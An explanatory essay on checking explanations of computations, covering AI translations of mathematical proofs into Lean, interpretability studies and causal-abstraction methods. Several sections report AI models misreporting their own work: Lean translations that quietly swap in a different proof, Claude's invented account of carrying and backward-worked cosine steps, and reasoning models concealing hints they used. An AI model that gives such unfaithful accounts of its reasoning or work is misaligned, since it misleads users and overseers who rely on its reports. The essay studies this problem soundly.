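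Their simplest example is the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof of it that first factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and then uses the claim that both factors are nonnegative for these values of x. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The second step is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

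They gave this argument to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument as a Lean proof. Lean accepted the resulting file, which used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in which the square can't be negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. A user could easily have taken this valid proof of the same theorem as confirmation of the false argument.

A translation can also replace a correct proof with a different correct proof. Bastounis and colleagues supplied a correct proof that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. Their proof changes to coordinates in which A has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum is a sum of squared eigenvalues. The chatbot's translation keeps the original coordinates and shows that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For A = [[1,2],[2,−1]], the eigenvalues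 are √5 and −√5, whose squares add up to 5 + 5 = 10, and the squares of the entries add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only the chatbot's.

This happens because the AI usually drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the reasoning has stayed the same. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

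Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can "blow up", or become infinite in some respect, after a finite time, and published a Lean version alongside the paper. One estimate in the paper involves a function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and a second function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. It bounds the second function's derivatives by those of F. Bounding m derivatives requires m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the closest Lean theorem.

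The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency of some size k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the strength of the waves falls at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the second function multiplies this by kᵐ, and getting from F to the second function can multiply it by k once more, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions the number of frequencies of size about k is proportional to k, so the total behaves like the sum of k × 1/k³ = 1/k², which is finite. With only three extra derivatives it would behave like the sum of 1/k, which grows without limit. The Lean proof uses a cruder bound that needs a fifth extra derivative, which leaves 1/k⁴.

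The paper's estimate is stronger than the Lean estimate because it reaches the same kind of conclusion from a weaker assumption, so it implies the Lean estimate but doesn't follow from it. This mismatch is a good reason to doubt that Lean checked the paper line by line. It gives little reason to doubt the paper's estimate, since the argument for four derivatives is short and a mathematician can check it by hand.

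A second mismatch affects a longer argument. To show that two solutions of the equations must be equal, the paper bounds a term involving pressure by a measure of the size of the difference between their velocities. The bound in the Lean version also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies, and it is derived from different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare, so here a reader can't treat the Lean version as a slightly weaker form of the written one.

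They say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and that OpenAI's written argument needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI describes its files as formalisations of "the results presented" in its papers, which can fairly be read to mean only the main theorems and not each step towards them. On that reading, the written steps still need a human check.

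Bastounis and colleagues also make a more sweeping claim, that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument uses definitions that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers, counting zero. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean's usual function for finding a smallest number returns 0 when there is none, so a careless translation sets n to 0, and the proofs that follow are about 0. With more complicated equations, no program can always tell whether such an n exists, so none can always tell whether the text has a faithful translation.

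This result covers every text that anyone could write, and it limits human translators as well as programs. Either may still be able to translate a particular paper faithfully. A translator could also state the doubtful assumption as "if such an n exists", without settling whether it is true.

Their evidence from practice is more worrying. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta's paper claimed success on 56% of the target statements, but the Lean user Jack McCarthy reported that he could not find a single accurate one. Another user, Brian Nugent, found that the successes in algebraic geometry were exactly what Lean's library already contained. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

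Translating a Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to check the translation. The short expositions of the Riemann hypothesis proof have the same problem. But a reader can pick a numbered estimate in the paper, find out which formal theorem corresponds to it, and compare the assumptions. Someone who can't follow either proof can still notice a 4 in one statement and a 5 in the other.

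### How a language model adds 36 and 59

When people ask a language model how it reached an answer, it usually gives a sensible explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares one such explanation with what researchers found inside the network.

The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model since superseded. They looked for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". When the model added 36 and 59, they found two paths working at the same time. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used something like a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

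When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method, which schools teach, does give 95, but it isn't what the researchers saw the model do. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and separately learned to add from feedback on its next-word predictions. If so, its training never required its explanation to match its method.

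The researchers also tested whether the features did what their names suggest. The "6 plus 9" feature is active in some surprising places, including citations of scientific journals. A journal that began in 1960 reaches volume 36 in 1995, and the model can find the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced that feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. Correctly predicting the effect of such a change is better evidence than a pattern alone.

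But this account is simplified too. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that the tools may create some of what it finds. So the study can't rule out that something like carrying happens in a part of the network that the researchers didn't see, but it does show that the model's explanation leaves out two paths that help to produce the answer.

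Kantamneni and Tegmark, using other tools, describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. On a dial with ten hours, moving 9 hours on from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 15, while the height on the staircase can keep track of the number's size. Neither this account nor Anthropic's involves carrying. The two may describe the same process in different terms, or these models may add in another way.

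Explanations can go more seriously wrong when the question is too hard. Researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five, and told it that a person had got 4 by hand. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. It had worked backwards from the person's answer, dividing 4 by 5, but presented its steps as if it had computed the cosine first. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755.

A reader can catch that kind of invention with a calculator, because one of the stated steps is false. The explanation about carrying has no false steps, so the reader has to look at the model's mistakes instead. Forgetting to carry can only cause an error when the last digits add up to ten or more. If a model answered 79 or 99 to 32 + 57, where there is nothing to carry, a bad estimate would explain the mistake better than the method the model described.

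### Whether models mention the hints they use

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer, and many people treat this working as a record of how the model decided. Researchers can test whether it is one by asking a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentioned that influence in its working.

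Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two models in 2025. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions, 300 of them from a broad test of academic subjects and 198 from a set of difficult science questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to that answer after reading a hint, and in 69.7% of them the reasoning acknowledged it. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

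| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

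In a sixth kind of hint, Young always put the wrong answer in position A. This hint changed few answers and added no text that a model could mention, so he left it out of the comparison.

Scores also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, so a reader can't assume that a larger model's account of itself will be more complete.

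These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For his main figures, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. He also used a program that searched for words such as "professor" and passed unclear cases to three other models. For the hint about the professor, the first method gave 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%. It seems that the tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often presented the professor's opinion as something they had noticed rather than as the reason for their answer.

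The same problem affects comparisons between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model or his judge's broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. The two figures therefore don't show that the model became more open about its reasons.

Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. An unsure model may change its answer after any change in a question's wording. If it switches at random from the correct answer to one of the three wrong ones, it will pick the hinted one a third of the time. It would then be right not to mention the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so his test can't distinguish these cases from real concealment.

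Readers who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its working. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer may simply leave out most of the working, as people's answers do. In a related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) found no acknowledgement in either the working or the answer in 11.8% of 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint.

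A reasonable objection to this approach is that explanations omitting a hint may be incomplete without being false, since nobody lists every influence on a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests this by having a model explain the same answer many times and counting how often at least one explanation acknowledges the hint. For a hint about a professor's opinion, one small model reached almost 90% with sixteen tries. Two other models improved less and stayed below 50%. Extra tries made little difference with two other kinds of hint.

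Allowing sixteen tries is generous, because a model that mentioned the hint 13% of the time on every question would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once. But about seven times out of eight, a reader who saw only one explanation wouldn't learn of the hint. The objection is right that leaving out the hint doesn't always mean the explanation is false, but this doesn't help someone who has to rely on a single explanation.

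*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning changes when different conditions lead it to give the opposite answer to the same question. Excluding the part that credits the answer to a source, the reasoning behind opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, and two others changed their answers too rarely to judge. Two honest arguments may share nine steps and differ in the tenth, so high similarity doesn't prove that an account is unfaithful. But if the tenth step only chooses which source to believe, the other nine don't explain the answer.

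A reader also cannot tell much from the length of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful explanations tended to be longer, but Young saw no consistent relation between length and acknowledgement across his 12 models. A more useful sign of an unfaithful explanation is that the answer changes when the reader changes a detail the explanation never mentions. For example, the reader can remove the professor's opinion, or have the professor favour a different answer, and ask again. This takes several repetitions, because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

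### When an account feels complete

Even a true account can mislead people who overestimate how much it explains. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these work. After that they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms.

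A general loss of confidence can't explain all of this. People also overestimated how well they knew facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, but by less. They seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding of mechanisms, perhaps because mechanisms have several levels. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer an easier question than the one asked. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, and knowing that can feel like knowing how the speaker works.

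People can make the same mistake with accounts of computations. Someone who knows that a chess table "works backwards from checkmate" knows something true and useful, and may feel able to explain the 549-move win. The model's account of carrying the 1 is even more satisfying, because readers add that way themselves and have no reason to ask for more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI may make the illusion worse, because people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they already know.

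The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that the feeling of clarity can also stop people from looking further. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a signal that they have thought about something for long enough, and Nguyen thinks the feeling of clarity is that signal. Relying on it is often sensible, because people who understand something can easily sort its parts, see connections and explain it. But an account can make all this feel easy without giving people any understanding. Someone who wants to mislead people can design an account to have this effect, and has an advantage over an honest writer, who also has to be accurate. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical scores that institutions use to measure complicated things.

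Good evidence supports part of this argument. *The Flatland Fallacy*, which criticises psychologists' preference for simple theories, cites research in which people felt sure they knew something they could not then recall. Together with Rozenblit and Keil's results, this research shows that people can feel they understand something when they don't. It doesn't show that the feeling makes them stop investigating, which Nguyen's argument also requires.

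Researchers could test that step by giving two groups the same false account of a program, written clearly for one and clumsily for the other, and letting both groups run the program to check it. If readers of the clear version ran as many checks and found the mistake as often, that would count against Nguyen. The researchers would also have to ask people why they stopped checking, because readers of the clumsy version might give up out of boredom. Evidence that clear accounts are usually right would also weaken his argument, because stopping sooner would then do little harm.

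Clarity can also help people find mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues could find the missing derivative because both the paper and the Lean file gave an exact number. Nobody could have found the error if they had only said "enough derivatives". Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, similarly thinks scientists can guard against false confidence by treating explanations as provisional, since every explanation is incomplete. He recommends writing theories as formal models and recording predictions before the data arrive. On this view, the test of a clear account is whether it commits its author to something that could turn out to be wrong. Nguyen could accept this, since he objects to people stopping before they check.

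A reader can find out how much an account explains by trying to use it, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to. Someone who thinks they understand how a program works backwards from checkmate to fill in a chess table can try to say what it does when White captures a piece. If they have forgotten that the program needs the smaller tables, they will get stuck and find that "works backwards from checkmate" left something out.

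## What a verifiable account of the process must contain

An account of the process must be specific enough that people can find its gaps by trying to use it. Suppose a neural network has learned to add three numbers, and an analyst says that it "adds the first two first". The analyst hasn't said whether this is true of all numbers or only small ones, or where in the network to find the first sum. Without those details, no experiment could show that the claim is wrong.

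Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks do internally, has no agreed standard for such claims. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that attention is now shifting from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. A reviewer can already ask for seven things:

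1. The question the account answers and the range of cases it covers. "How does this network add three whole numbers from 0 to 99?" is narrow enough to test, and "How does this network work?" is not.
2. The simple model, written so that a person or a short program can run it. Here it is "add the first two numbers, then add the third to their sum".
3. The linking rule, which matches each part of the simple model to parts of the network and gives a way to read values from them. For example, a certain weighted sum of twenty neurons in the second layer might equal the first sum.
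4. Predictions for ordinary runs and for interventions, in which someone changes a value inside the network during a run.
5. An error rate on cases that the analyst did not use to build the account.
6. The scores of rival accounts on the same tests.
7. Enough material for someone else to repeat the tests: the trained network, the linking rule, the inputs, the code and a record of earlier versions of the account that failed.

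Language models' explanations of their own answers rarely contain more than a simple model of the process. Claude's description of carrying the 1 gives a clear method of addition, but it doesn't identify any part of the network that does the carrying.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple model matches a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues offer it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, credits Geiger's group with first applying the idea to AI models.

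In this theory, the simple model is a set of variables with a fixed rule for computing each from earlier ones. The linking rule translates the network's activity into values of those variables. The match is exact if changing something in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model. The test for a closed description also requires that the order make no difference.

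In practice, analysts use the interchange test, which moves a value from one run into another. Take the network that adds three numbers. The analyst runs it on (1,2,3) and on (4,5,7), copies the activity of the part that supposedly holds the first sum from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the part holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Other accounts of what that part holds lead to other predictions:

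| Numbers added first | Partial sum for (1,2,3) | Partial sum for (4,5,7) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Last two | 5 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| First and last | 4 | 11 | 11 + 2 = 13 |

All three accounts give 6 for (1,2,3) when nobody interferes, so the network's ordinary results can't be used to tell which is right. The swap distinguishes the first account from the other two, but a different pair of runs is needed to distinguish those two from each other. With (4,6,9) as the second run, the three predictions are 13, 16 and 15. If the output stays at 6 whatever the analyst swaps in, the network isn't using that part for the sum.

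Analysts repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction. They call this score interchange intervention accuracy. They usually swap in only values that some real input produces, so a perfect score for numbers up to 99 doesn't show what would happen if the first sum were set to 500, a value none of those inputs produces.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the network has added anything by that point. Suppose the part stores the first two numbers separately, as 4 and 5, and the network adds them later. Moving the pair into the first run still gives 12, and every other swap also matches the account. The linking rule has done the addition by translating "4 and 5" as "9". The analyst could check for this by comparing the part's activity on inputs that begin with 4 and 5 with its activity on inputs that begin with 3 and 6. If the activity differs,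 the part contains more than the sum.

### One network, thousands of accounts

Several accounts can also pass the same tests. For example, a network small enough to check by hand can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the network has two intermediate neurons. The first, p, is the sum of the inputs. The second, q, is three times the sum minus 2, or 0 if that is negative. The output is 2p − q.

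| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

One analyst counts p as "on" when it is at least 1, and q as "on" only when it is 4. Then p computes OR, q computes AND, and the network computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. A second analyst counts p as on only when it is 2, and q as on when it is at least 1. Now p computes AND and q computes OR, yet both accounts fit every possible input.

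We can decide between the two accounts by taking a run with one 0 and one 1 and replacing p with its value from the run with two 0s. This swap makes the output 0 − 1 = −1, which we can count as 0 because it is below one half. The first analyst predicts 0, because the OR neuron is now off. The second predicts 1, because on that account p was already off, so the swap changes nothing. The first account passes this swap and all the others.

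Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in trained networks small enough to search thoroughly. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 accounts in all.

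They then ran interchange tests on just two candidate algorithms for XOR. They found 159 mappings from an algorithm to the network that passed every swap, including at least one for each algorithm.

The first total is so large because ordinary runs constrain the readings very little. The inputs have only four combinations, apart from some added noise, and there is often more than one place to draw the line between "off" and "on", as with p. These choices multiply from neuron to neuron. Swaps are stricter, but they can't always determine which layer holds a value. If a value stays the same through two layers, swapping it in either layer has the same effect, so accounts that place it in different layers can both pass the test.

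Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible if they place a value in different layers, even when both describe the same algorithm. Many readers wouldn't care about that difference. But the conflict is real when two different algorithms both get perfect scores, because the account was meant to establish which one the network uses.

The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median for perfect matches to an algorithm rose from eight to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though adding gates beyond four produced no noticeable further reduction. Networks that have to do many things with the same neurons may therefore have fewer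 valid accounts. But a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

One way to choose between accounts is to prefer the smallest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since it would be odd to reject a completely different account only because it has one more neuron. It is also hard to tell whether an account is the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example that amounts to a network with three parts, whose outputs y, x and x are combined by XOR. The two copies of x cancel, so the result is y. Removing any one part changes the result, but removing both copies of x doesn't. An analyst who tests parts one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, would conclude that the network needs all three.

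Some people may not need a unique account. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output could use any of the 45,543 readings. That wouldn't work for predicting what happens when a neuron fails, because readings that agree on ordinary runs may disagree about failures, as the two analysts' accounts of p and q do. This is one reason to state the question at the start.

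### When the linking rule does the work

The linking rule that translated "4 and 5" as "9" did a small part of the network's job. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted rule can do nearly all of it. With such a rule, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes every interchange test on any network that performs the task.

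The assumptions are fairly mild. The inputs must be things we can list one by one, such as sentences or digital images. Different inputs must produce different activity in every layer. In each layer, some pattern of activity must lead to each possible output. The network needs enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps, and it must get the task right.

The proof uses the linking rule as a huge lookup table. Suppose every input to the adding network produces a different pattern of activity in some layer. A flexible enough rule can then assign each pattern its own label. It labels the pattern for (1,2,3) "first sum 3, everything else as in (1,2,3)" and the pattern for (4,5,7) "first sum 9, everything else as in (4,5,7)". Swapping the second pattern's first sum into the first creates a new label, "first sum 9, everything else as in (1,2,3)".

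To finish the test, the analyst has to turn this label back into activity in the network. No ordinary run produced the label, so the rule can assign it any unused pattern of activity that makes the network output 12, and the assumptions guarantee that such a pattern exists. The account therefore passes even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately.

This trick fails if the network has discarded information the account needs. Suppose a layer keeps only the first number and the sum of the last two. Then (1,2,3) and (1,3,2) produce the same activity, 1 and 5. The account that starts by adding the first two numbers needs a sum of 3 for the first input and 4 for the second, and no rule can read two different values from the same activity. So some accounts can fail even when any linking rule is allowed. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers,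 the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly keep all inputs distinct before training. They think trained networks come close to this in practice.

Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the next word should be "Juana". The simple model has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tested this model on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task.

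Analysts usually train a linking rule, adjusting it until the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. When Sutter and colleagues used a neural network as the rule, the account got a perfect score on untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't do the task, so the ability must have come from the rule. The score was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the rule's training data.

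The theorem guarantees only that a suitable rule exists, not that anyone can find one that works on new cases. The error rate on unseen cases is therefore especially important, as is how much those cases differ from the ones used to find the rule. Testing on new sentences with familiar names would not have exposed the problem.

### Restricting the linking rules

The natural response is to allow only simple linking rules, most often linear ones, which compute each value as a weighted sum of neuron activities. A weighted sum can't store the answers for arbitrary inputs. In the experiment with names, linear rules came close to a perfect score only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress. We should expect this pattern if the test measures something the model has learned.

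Networks may store some information in nonlinear forms. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this, including Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on numbers arranged along a helix. If a linear rule fails, the account may be wrong, or the network may store the right value in a form the rule can't decode.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of rules can matter. A network's output had to be true if two pairs of items both matched or neither did, and false if only one did. With linear rules, the results for the individual pairs were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third. With more flexible rules, they were easy to find in all three. Only an analyst limited to linear rules would conclude that the third layer treats the information differently. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two kinds of rule.

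Even linear rules sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer themselves. Simple rules also don't guarantee a unique account. The 45,543 readings of the XOR network used only cut-offs on single neurons.

So an analyst has to restrict the linking rules, and should justify the restriction and settle on it before running the tests. A useful check is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the account fits the untrained copy just as well, the fit is not evidence of what the network learned. In the experiment with names, linear rules would have done reasonably well on this check, while the flexible rule would have failed it completely.

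### Testing a whole range of inputs

An error rate from a sample can also miss failures between the sampled cases. Hadad and colleagues studied this with circuits in small networks that classify images. They asked whether the circuit's output stays close to the full network's output for every possible image that differs from one in a given set by at most a small amount.

No one can test infinitely many images one at a time, so they joined the network and the circuit into a larger network with a shared input. They gave this to a verification program, which uses bounds on each layer to prove that the two outputs can never differ by more than a set tolerance. They compared circuits built with this proof at every step with circuits built by testing samples:

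| Images | Sampled circuits that held for the whole range | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with proofs held for the whole range, and they were only slightly larger. For everyday objects they had about 19 components on average instead of 16.

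The percentages make sampling look worse than it is for many purposes. A circuit fails this test if it disagrees with the network on a single image in the range, however unlikely that image is to come up. A user who cares about typical photographs may be satisfied with a low error rate on a random sample. But someone who relies on the circuit when an opponent can choose the image needs the proof. Even the proof covers only images close to the ones in the original set.

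### Judging an account by the proof it allows

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less work than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to measure the quality of an account. They turned the account into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better account should give a shorter calculation or a guarantee closer to the true accuracy.

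A false account can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the account against the network and assumes the worst about everything the account leaves out. A bad account produces a low guarantee, often zero.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so in the list 10, 12, 11, 5 the 12 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 11 and about 12 times as much as the 10.

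They wrote 102 different proofs. Four of them show the trade-off between length and tightness:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The account of attention and copying | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same account without one mathematical refinement | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

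The second proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers, because if the network is right on all the simpler lists related to a given list, it is also right on that list. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size to treat many small numbers together. It is 16 times shorter than the second, but the guarantee drops by a further 25 points because the account is only approximately true.

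Gross and colleagues also compared networks while keeping the length of the proof about the same. The closer a network's attention came to depending on size alone, the higher its guarantee tended to be, as one would expect if the guarantee measures how faithful the account is. But the guarantee also depends on how the proof combines the worst cases. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same account and about the same number of operations, yet a better method of combining the worst cases doubles the guarantee. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the account is poor or that the person who wrote the proof overlooked a better method.

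### A dispute about shuffles

Researchers have used networks that combine shuffles to test this method on rival accounts. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and it must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that these networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), recreated the same set-up but concluded that neurons sort the shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the second card to fourth place. Stander and colleagues had enough detail to repeat the original experiment, so the disagreement was clearly about the explanation and not about two different kinds of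 network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure missing from both earlier accounts. In the simplest case, the network represents the five cards as five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each shuffle rearranges the points. The patterns described in the earlier accounts follow from this structure.

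To turn their account into a proof, Wu and colleagues built an ideal network that follows it exactly. This network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so a single run shows how far the correct answer's score leads the others. The program then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the correct answer leads by 10 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also be right.

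Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input, and the advantage should grow with the number of shuffles. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Inspecting those failures showed them where their understanding was incomplete, because many of the networks departed from the account in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the pairs of points.

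The proof that Wu and colleagues built from the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The networks do contain the patterns the account describes, so this result doesn't make the account false. But the account doesn't specify how the neurons' contributions combine, so the proof has to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

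Wu and colleagues found a different weakness in interventions. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by intervening in a network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. In this case, a good guarantee was strong evidence for an account, but a poor one was only weak evidence against it. Interventions could provide strong evidence against an account but only weak evidence for it. A reviewer should ask for both kinds of evidence when they are available.

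### How far these proofs have scaled

The networks for finding the largest number and for combining shuffles each have only one main layer, and people had to write the proofs by hand. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues wrote a similar proof for networks that add numbers on a clock face, which is also a small, well-defined task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work and reports a test on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method starts from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary of features that describes the activity in many layers at once. The same procedure could in principle turn any network's crosscoder into a proof, but the errors in this test are so large that the proof guarantees nothing useful about the whole model. It does give a meaningful bound for some individual layers. Many current models are thousands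 of times larger.

The main difficulty is that errors can build up from layer to layer. The proof has to multiply the largest possible error from the previous layer by the most that the next layer could magnify it, then add the next layer's own error. If every layer can at worst double an error and adds one unit of its own, the bound after ten layers is 1,023 units. The real error may be far smaller because many errors cancel, but the proof can't include that unless someone can explain why they cancel.

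Gross and colleagues met the same problem even in their small networks. When they simplified several matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. As one remedy, they suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst possible one. That might work for larger networks, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

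## A worked case: the 2026 computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

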